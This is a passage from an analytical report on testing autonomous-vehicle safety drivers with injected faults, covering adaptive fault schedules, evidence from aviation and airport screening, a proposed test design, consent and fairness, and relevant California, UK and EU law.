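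| Judging fitness | Same for everyone | Same for everyone | Random, by the same rule | Same minimum for everyone |
| Estimating combined safety | As in the vehicle's real failures | As in the vehicle's real failures | Spread over the whole shift | Enough in total, across a representative group of drivers |

Adapting faults to the driver is easiest to justify in training. A driver who always catches a steering drift but waits too long when the system fails to brake will gain more from practising the braking fault. Beginners can start with mild faults, which makes an accident on the track less likely.

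The company needs little evidence to give a driver extra practice, since a wrong choice wastes only some time. Wrong choices will be common, though. A driver who misses 10% of every type of fault and completes four trials with each of five types has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of missing at least one. The company will therefore usually find an apparent weakness even though the driver is equally good at all five.

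Adapting faults to the driver can also reduce the number of trials a company needs to judge fitness. The company learns little about a driver's limits from a fault the driver almost always handles. If the chance *p* of handling a fault falls with severity along a logistic curve, a common S-shaped model, the information from one pass-or-fail trial is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). A trial that the driver has a 50% chance of passing then gives about as much information as 25 trials with a 99% chance.

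Some computerised exams give candidates questions close to their own level and score the difficulty reached instead of the share of correct answers. A company could do the same with faults if it first tested many drivers to find out how hard each fault was. The faults would also need to have the same order of difficulty for every driver. A few dozen drivers are probably too few to establish that, and they would become less surprised with every trial.

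Without that preparation, adapting the faults to each driver can erase the differences the company wants to measure. If the software makes faults harder after each success and easier after each miss, good and bad drivers will end up missing a similar share.

To estimate the safety of driver and vehicle together, a company needs faults that resemble the vehicle's real ones. For example, a test vehicle might have nine mild failures and one severe failure every 10,000 miles, and its driver might miss 2% of the mild ones and 60% of the severe ones. The expected number of unhandled failures in that distance is

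9 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.60 = 0.78

If the company had tested the driver only with mild faults, it would expect 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 misses, about a quarter of the true figure. If half of its injected faults had been severe, it would expect 3.1 misses using the overall miss rate of 31%, about four times the true figure. Calculating a separate miss rate for each kind of fault corrects the overestimate but not the underestimate, because a driver tested only with mild faults has no results for severe ones.

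### Predictable faults and records that confirm themselves

Drivers can learn the rule that selects their faults. If missing a fault always leads to extra faults in the next session, drivers will be ready for them after a miss and can relax when they haven't missed any.

A fixed number of faults per session is also predictable, since a driver who knows there will be exactly one can stop worrying once it has happened. The company could instead divide four hours of driving into 24 blocks of ten minutes and give each block an independent 1-in-24 chance of a fault. The average would still be one per session, but 36% of sessions would have none and 26% would have two or more. A driver could not predict the next fault from the number so far or the time since the last one.

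Injecting more faults for drivers who have missed one can make them look worse than they are. Suppose two drivers each miss 5% of faults, but one has an unlucky miss in the first session. If the company then gives that driver 40 faults over the next three months and the other driver 10, it should expect two misses from the first driver and 0.5 from the second. A manager who counts misses will conclude that the first driver is four times worse, and may order even more tests for that driver.

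Using miss rates instead of counts avoids this mistake, but a driver with a good record can still be given too few faults to reveal a decline. If the second driver's miss rate rises to 20%, the chance of at least one miss is 89% with ten faults but only 36% with two.

### Evidence from airport screening

Airport security officers, like safety drivers, watch for events that rarely happen. Many countries require threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags. When an officer spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was artificial. As *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains, officers whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must attend remedial training. AVSC similarly recommends using safety drivers' history to decide who needs more training.

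The paper's experiments add artificial targets to a search for rare ones and test whether the benefit extends to real targets that look different, and whether it depends on the feedback. The same questions apply to injected faults. Practising with steering drifts may not help a driver notice that the car has failed to brake, and drivers may do better only while they believe faults are common.

Artificial threats can also be unconvincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of the projected images. They note that visual flaws and unrealistic scenarios could make threat image projection less effective. Injected faults can have giveaways too, such as an engineer reaching for a laptop, or a jerk at the start of a fault that would naturally develop slowly. A driver who learns these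 signs could do well in tests and still miss real faults.

The largest difference is that an injected steering fault moves the vehicle, whereas an artificial weapon does not make a bag dangerous. A harmless equivalent on public roads would be a vibration that the driver must acknowledge, like the one Lohani and colleagues used, but it would not test whether the driver notices silent faults. Airport practice therefore supports regular testing and remedial training, but not injecting driving faults in traffic.

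### Evidence from pilot training

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes research by Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, who tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. In their 2013 paper, 18 pilots faced three kinds of emergency, both as they knew them from training and in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot.

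These pilots had often practised the right response but had less practice at recognising when they needed it. Similarly, a safety driver who knows that the fault always comes on the third lap could pass a closed-course test without showing that they can recognise an unexpected fault. The results also suggest that predictable tests can make people look more alike than they are, so a company might overlook its weakest drivers.

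Training with varied faults may help drivers respond to unexpected ones. In a 2018 simulator study, Annemarie Landman and colleagues reported that pilots who had practised with unpredictable and varied scenarios did better when they later faced an unexpected problem. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites Landman and colleagues for the idea that such training could reduce the startle response in a real emergency. This evidence supports varying the faults, but not choosing them from each driver's history. A company could probably get the same benefit by giving every driver a random selection.

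It is hard to surprise people who know they are in a test. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* included more scenarios designed for surprise than for startle because surprising enough pilots was expected to be hard. The surprise scenarios used events that were rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain, and the startle scenarios used sudden, loud or threatening ones. A violent swerve may startle a safety driver without testing whether that driver would notice a quiet failure. All of this evidence comes from pilots, most of it in simulators, so it can guide the design of tests for safety drivers but cannot predict their results.

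### A mixed design

A company can get most of the benefits of adapting faults to the driver by keeping practice separate from the tests it uses to judge drivers.

Each driver faces the same 12 core faults a year on a closed course: three each of mild steering drift, severe steering drift, weak braking and missing braking. The faults are silent and occur during ordinary test work, though some sessions have none. Software sets their order and timing at random, and nobody in the vehicle knows when one will come. For each fault, the company logs when it began, the driver's first steering or braking input, the safety margin and whether the driver missed the fault.

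In separate practice sessions, trainers use each driver's history to choose the type, severity and number of faults. Practice results do not count towards fitness. The company uses the driver's next core faults to judge whether the practice worked, since practice results could improve just because the trainer chose easier faults.

If each of the 30 drivers handled all 12 of their core faults, 360 in total, the company could be 95% confident that the fleet's average miss rate for such faults was below about 0.8%. For a single driver, the limit would be about 22%.

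#### Limits on severity

The backup should be able to correct every fault in the space available. For example, if the driver had not responded to the severe steering fault after 1.5 s, the backup could remove it. By then the car would have moved 2.25 m sideways. Stopping this drift at a net deceleration of 3 m/s² would take another 1.5 m, so the track would need at least 3.75 m of clear space on that side, plus a reserve.

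On a wide track, the lane line 0.9 m from the edge of the car can be just paint, so a driver who crosses it has missed the fault but has not hit anything. The backup must wait until the 0.73 s time budget has run out. Otherwise it would correct the fault before the company could tell whether the driver was too late.

The backup could be an automatic system or a trained person with a second set of pedals, like the BMW instructors in Phoenix. An automatic backup should not share software or sensors with the system under test, because one failure could then disable both. After the Tempe crash, Uber's internal review recommended an independent automatic braking system, and Uber later kept Volvo's driver assistance switched on during tests, according to the NTSB. Drivers who know about a backup may rely on it, so the company should tell them that it acts only after they miss a fault.

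#### Stopping rules

A session should end if the backup fails a check, the driver asks to stop, or the driver shows signs of sleepiness. The company should not inject a fault to see how a sleepy driver responds, because the signs of sleepiness are already enough reason to end the drive.

The company also needs a rule for when missed faults should trigger a review of the driver. The table gives the chance that a driver triggers a review within 12 core faults.

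| Driver's true miss rate | Review after one miss | Review after two misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 2% |
| 10% | 72% | 34% |
| 20% | 93% | 73% |

If every driver missed 2% of faults, the one-miss rule would send six or seven of the 30 drivers to a review each year, and the two-miss rule would send fewer than one. But the two-miss rule would fail to flag about a quarter of the drivers who miss one fault in five. A reasonable compromise is to give a driver extra core faults after one miss and, after two, to keep the driver off public roads until the review is complete.

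The company should fix the number of extra faults in advance. A driver who misses one fault in five has a 51% chance of handling three in a row. If the company allows three attempts at this test, the chance of passing at least once rises to 88%. These rules apply to drivers who were trying to do the job. If the cabin video shows a driver watching television, the company can act after the first miss.

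If a driver takes over before the injected fault begins, the company should log the takeover without counting it as a failure, and schedule another fault for a later session.

### Changing duties, shifts or crews instead

Driver history can also guide when, where and with whom a driver works. If a driver's attention regularly drops late at night, moving them to a day shift addresses the problem, whereas injecting more faults at night would only measure it. AVSC already recommends adjusting breaks to the complexity of the roads, the maturity of the system and the driver's rest since the last shift. A company could also give a driver a second crew member or simpler routes. These changes are easy to reverse, so they require less certainty than a dismissal does. However, a driver who loses night pay may reasonably ask for the evidence.

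These changes also affect the driver's record. A driver on quiet daytime routes will face fewer and easier failures and may appear to improve without getting better. The company would still need the core faults to compare that driver with colleagues on harder routes.

Sometimes a company can reduce the risk for all its drivers at once. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its vehicles to a one-mile loop and 25 mph.

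A company could also limit the automated steering so that no fault could accelerate the car sideways at more than 1 m/s². In the steering example, this would raise the shortest time budget from 0.73 to 1.16 s, and driver B would stay in the lane. The extra 0.43 s is more than twice the difference between A and B on the severe fault. However, the limit would also prevent the system from swerving sharply to avoid a crash, so it would suit early tests at low speed better than tests of a nearly finished system.

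## Consent, fairness and the law on using driver records

Safety drivers cannot agree to each injected fault in advance, because the test measures how they respond to faults they don't expect. Many also cannot easily refuse the tests, because they could lose their jobs. A company can still justify unannounced faults on a closed course if it tells drivers about the programme, limits the danger and restricts how managers use the results. Unannounced faults are much harder to justify on public roads, where other people would share the risk without knowing it.

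The law leaves most of these choices to the company. California's rules cover who may work as a safety driver and what their training must include, UK guidance recommends measuring drivers' performance, and EU law limits what employers may do with the data. None of them calls for adapting faults to the individual driver.

### Consent and notice

A safety driver who signs a form agreeing to injected faults may have had no real choice. If refusing leads to fewer shifts or dismissal, the signature shows only that the driver knew about the tests. Consent is more voluntary if drivers who refuse can move to another job at the same pay, such as reviewing logs, but a small company may have no such job to offer.

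A company can argue that it does not need free consent to test drivers, because taking over from a failing system is the central duty of the job and other people's lives depend on it. Airport screeners and airline pilots also face regular tests as a condition of employment. This is a good argument for testing drivers, but not for every kind of test, because a safety driver could be hurt in a swerving car, whereas a screener who misses a fake weapon comes to no harm.

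General notice is enough if it covers everything except the moment and type of the next fault. Drivers should know how often faults occur on average, how severe they can be, where they happen, what backup exists, what the company records and what happens if they miss one. They will still have little idea when to expect the next fault. If a driver spends 40 four-hour sessions a year on the closed course and software spreads 12 faults across them at random, any ten-minute period has about a 1.25% chance of containing one. Notice will still make drivers somewhat more alert on the course than on the road, so the results may look slightly too good.

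The company should withhold the timing of injected faults from drivers, but it should not lie about it. If a trainer promises a day without faults and then injects one, drivers have reason to doubt the next safety briefing, including a statement that the backup is working.

After each fault, the trainer should promptly tell the driver that it was deliberate. Otherwise the driver may report a defect that does not exist, or distrust a part of the system that works. The driver should also see the recorded reaction times and be able to add an explanation, such as having checked a mirror before steering.

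### Comparison with research on human subjects

Researchers who study people also have to balance being honest with participants against the need to surprise them. US research rules would not usually bind a testing company. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a company that only wants to know which of its drivers need practice is not doing that. If it ran the same tests as part of a federally funded study, the rules could apply.

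The rules exempt some "benign behavioral interventions", such as online games and puzzles, from full review. The interventions must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a lasting effect. If researchers deceive participants about the study, the participants must have agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled. A simulated fault might qualify, but a sudden swerve in a real car is hard to describe as harmless.

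Outside this exemption, an ethics board can let researchers change or leave out parts of the consent process. The table shows how the main conditions in Northeastern University's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023) apply to an unannounced fault.

| Condition for research | Unannounced fault on a closed course |
|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | Plausible for a mild drift on a wide, empty track, doubtful for a severe swerve at speed |
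| The research would be impracticable otherwise | True of hiding the timing, but not of hiding the whole programme |
| No adverse effect on participants' rights and welfare | Hard to meet if a miss can cost the driver work |
| Information afterwards, where appropriate | Easy to meet, since the trainer can explain the fault within minutes |

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* applies this limit to any study at the university that deceives participants or withholds information from them.

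The condition on rights and welfare is the hardest for a company to meet. Researchers can protect participants by keeping the results from their employer, but a fitness test is meant to give the employer those results. Researchers also often let deceived participants withdraw their data. A company could not allow this in a fitness test, because drivers would withdraw the data on faults they missed. It would have to protect drivers in other ways, such as a second test, an appeal and full pay during a review.

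### People outside the vehicle

Research rules do little to protect pedestrians. They define a human subject as a person about whom the investigator obtains information, so someone crossing the road near a test vehicle would usually not count, even though a badly handled fault could kill them. A sign on the vehicle would not amount to consent, since people cannot reasonably avoid every street where a company tests.

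There is a serious argument for injecting faults on public roads. Other road users already face the system's natural faults without having agreed to them. If realistic tests identified drivers who would miss those faults, the total danger might fall.

The added danger depends heavily on the backup. Suppose 30 drivers each face one injected fault a week on public roads, or 1,500 faults in a 50-week year, and miss 2% of them. If the backup fails in 1% of those 30 misses, the company should expect 0.3 uncorrected faults a year, or about one every three years. The company would have created each of these dangers. To justify them, the tests would have to prevent more harm than they caused, and more than the same tests would prevent on a closed course, but no published evidence shows that they would.

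Weak drifts towards an empty shoulder, as in the Phoenix experiment, keep the risk small but are a poor test of whether a driver can handle severe faults. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's ban on such evaluations on public roads is therefore a sensible default.

### Harder and easier faults

A company that discovers a weakness in a driver has a duty to act on it. If it knows that a driver waits too long when the system brakes weakly but gives that driver only the standard training course, it leaves a known danger on the road. In US negligence cases, an employer's liability can depend on what it knew about an employee's unfitness. Acting early can also protect the driver. If Uber had checked the Tempe driver's earlier recordings for signs of distraction, it might have intervened before the crash that led to her prosecution.

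Giving harder faults to drivers with poor records is open to the objection that a poor record may reflect bad luck. A driver who missed two faults by chance could then face more frightening faults than colleagues, and would probably miss more of them. It is therefore easier to justify giving these drivers more practice than giving them harder practice. If a driver does need harder faults, the severity limits should be the same as for everyone else, and the driver should be able to see and dispute the record behind the decision.

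Test faults that are too easy can be more harmful than ones that are too hard, because nobody involved has a reason to complain. A trainer who wants to help a struggling driver, or a manager who is short of staff, could choose mild faults until the driver passes. The driver keeps the job and the company fills the shift, while people on the road bear the risk. Giving every driver the same core faults prevents this.

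### Age and disability

Software that chooses faults could treat older or disabled drivers differently even if it doesn't use their age or medical history. Sleep and heart-rate records may reveal an illness, a pregnancy or the effects of medication. A camera may mistake a naturally drooping eyelid for sleepiness. Age explains little of the difference in takeover performance between ordinary drivers, so a company has no good reason to choose faults by age.

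The choice of measurement can also disadvantage some drivers. A driver with arthritis may be slow to press a button but still steer in time. The safety margin is a fairer measure than the time to a button press because it reflects whether the driver prevented the harm. The company cannot lengthen the time budget for a disabled driver, since the car will reach the lane line just as soon, but the company may be able to adapt the seat or the controls.

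US disability law generally requires an employer to show that a test which screens out disabled people is related to the job and necessary for the business. California's employment rules on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, list measuring an applicant's reaction time as an example of a practice that may discriminate against people with certain disabilities.

A company can rarely tell from its own results whether a rule is biased. Suppose 10 of its 30 drivers are over 50, and a rule selects three of them and two of the 20 younger drivers for review. The rates are 30% and 10%, but a random selection of five drivers would include at least three of the older ones 19% of the time. The company therefore also has to examine what information the rule uses.

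### Reusing training results for discipline

Training works best when drivers can make mistakes without fear. If a manager can dismiss them for missing a fault in practice, they may take over at the slightest doubt, ask for easy faults or hide that they are tired. This makes the results less useful for finding weaknesses. Drivers may also feel cheated if the company said it was collecting the data to help them.

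But a promise never to use practice results would be irresponsible. If a driver repeatedly fails to respond, the company can't send that driver into traffic, even if the failures happened only in practice. A fair compromise is to take the driver off public roads at full pay and run the core faults earlier than planned. Only the core fault results would count towards a decision about the driver's job, except in cases of deliberate misconduct, such as watching television while driving.

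Even the core faults can mislead. Suppose one driver in ten misses 20% of them and the rest miss 2%.

| Result in 12 core faults | Chance that the driver is one of the weak ones |
|---|---|
| At least one miss | 32% |
| At least two misses | 78% |

A driver with two misses has a 78% chance of being weak. That is a strong reason to keep them off public roads while testing continues, but a poor one for dismissal, because about two in every nine drivers dismissed on that basis would be good.

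### The moral crumple zone

Driver records can also affect who takes the blame after a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame a human operator for an accident when that person had only limited control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

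One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired.

Human operators do not always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became widely known. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. The article is about public perceptions of blame and does not offer a theory of legal liability.

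Elish also applies the idea to the Tempe crash. After police released video of the driver looking down, news coverage soon focused on her. Elish points to the software's failures and questions whether a safety driver's job is reasonable at all, given how badly people perform when taking over at the last moment.

Tempe is only a partial example because the driver had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Someone watching the road could probably have stopped in time. But federal investigators also faulted Uber, and only the driver faced criminal charges.

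A history that lists only late reactions and misses makes it easy to blame the driver. The company should record each reaction time with the time budget, any alert, the hours the driver had already worked and the number of crew members. A driver who steers after 0.9 s misses a fault with a budget of 0.4 s, but almost any other driver would miss it too. If 25 of 30 drivers miss the same fault, the company should change the vehicle or the test instead of retraining the drivers.

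### California's rules on eligibility and training

Section 227.34 of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the 2026 rules, sets the conditions for working as a safety driver. The company must certify that each driver has held a valid licence for the previous three years, has no more than one violation point, and was not at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction or licence suspension for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs excludes a driver for ten years.

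Drivers have to keep meeting the requirements while they hold a permit. The company must enrol them in a programme through which the state notifies employers when a driver's record changes. It must immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies.

These rules already treat drivers differently because of their history, but only by admitting or excluding them. A person with two violation points cannot do the job, however well they respond to faults, while someone who often misses injected faults remains eligible under this section if their licence is clean. Another provision requires the driver to be capable of operating the vehicle safely in all test conditions, so a company that knew of a driver's serious weakness would find it hard to justify doing nothing.

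Section 227.36 requires training in which an experienced driver teaches the system's capabilities and limitations from behind the wheel. The training must include defensive driving, with practical experience in recovering from hazardous situations. It must also match the driver's experience with that type of system to the system's technical maturity.

Sections 227.34 and 227.36 govern eligibility and training. They do not require injected faults or forbid adapting them to individual drivers. A company could probably provide the required practical experience with skid exercises in an ordinary car. It could match experience to the system's maturity by giving new drivers a longer course on an early prototype, without looking at which faults each driver had missed. The company must send the department an outline of its course and report any material change within ten business days, so the state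 would probably learn of a programme that adapted faults in training.

The privacy terms in these rules do little to protect safety drivers. The California DMV defines personal information as data about the vehicle's registered owner, lessee or passengers, which leaves out the safety driver. California's general privacy law does cover employees of many larger companies.

SAE's industry standard J3018 also does not specify which driver records companies should keep, how long they should keep reaction times or who may see them. Its scope excludes the collection and retention of drivers' performance data, and it contains only reminders to follow privacy laws, keep auditable records and collect data good enough for a crash investigation.

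### UK guidance

A company needs no permit to run a trial with a safety driver in the UK, but it must have insurance, a roadworthy vehicle and a driver who is ready to take control. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* adds recommendations. Ignoring them may count against a company in court, but following them does not guarantee immunity. The details below come from the November 2023 version. Some wording may have changed since, because the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) lists a revision on 24 June 2026 meant to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements".

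The 2023 code comes closer than California's rules to supporting the use of driver history. Under the code, companies should not use people whose driving history suggests a risk to public safety, but it doesn't set a number of violations that would disqualify someone. It also recommends that companies train drivers continuously and consider how to measure their performance. Companies should monitor drivers' awareness and record distraction and inattention, especially before a change of control.

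The code recommends logging the time of each intervention and recording data at least ten times a second. The minimum rate is too coarse for some fitness tests, because the recorded start of a fault and the driver's response can each be off by up to 0.1 s. Driver A's safety margin in the severe steering fault described earlier was only 0.03 s. For incidents, the code suggests 50 recordings a second.

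Injecting silent faults on public roads would be hard to reconcile with the code. Under the code, which was not written for private test tracks, drivers should hear a warning when the technology fails, and companies should do enough private testing to avoid "undue additional risk to road users".

UK companies must follow data-protection law, even though the code is not binding. In the Department for Transport's summary, they must use personal data fairly and lawfully, keep it secure and delete it when it is no longer necessary. The department also suggests a privacy impact assessment. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026) sets requirements for the safety case, a company's documented argument that its trial is safe. A company could use fleet-wide miss rates as evidence in its safety case without naming individual drivers.

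### EU law on data and AI at work

The EU has no specific rules on injecting faults to test safety drivers, but its general laws on personal data and AI are stricter about monitoring workers than the UK code is. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, and regulators consider that employees can rarely give an employer such consent. A company would usually need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in safety that outweighs the intrusion.

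The GDPR also generally prevents an employer that collects reaction times for training from later using them for discipline, unless that purpose is compatible with the original one. Medical information, which could include some fatigue data, has extra protection. Drivers can ask for a copy of their data and, with some exceptions, have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as dismissal. The UK loosened its version of the rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. EU countries can add their own rules for employment, and in Germany a works council has a say in technology that monitors employees.

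The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to evaluate workers or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour. An AI model that used a driver's past misses to choose which faults to give them could be high-risk. A fixed rule written by a person, such as two extra faults after every miss, would probably not count as AI. Employers have to arrange human oversight of high-risk systems and tell workers before using them. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Whether employers have these duties in late 2026 depends on the Act as amended.

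Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble says that fatigue is not an emotion and gives detecting fatigue in professional drivers as an example, so the ban does not cover drowsiness cameras. But the preamble lists surprise as an emotion, so an AI system that looked for surprise in a driver's face, as researchers did in the track experiments, would have to rely on the safety exception.
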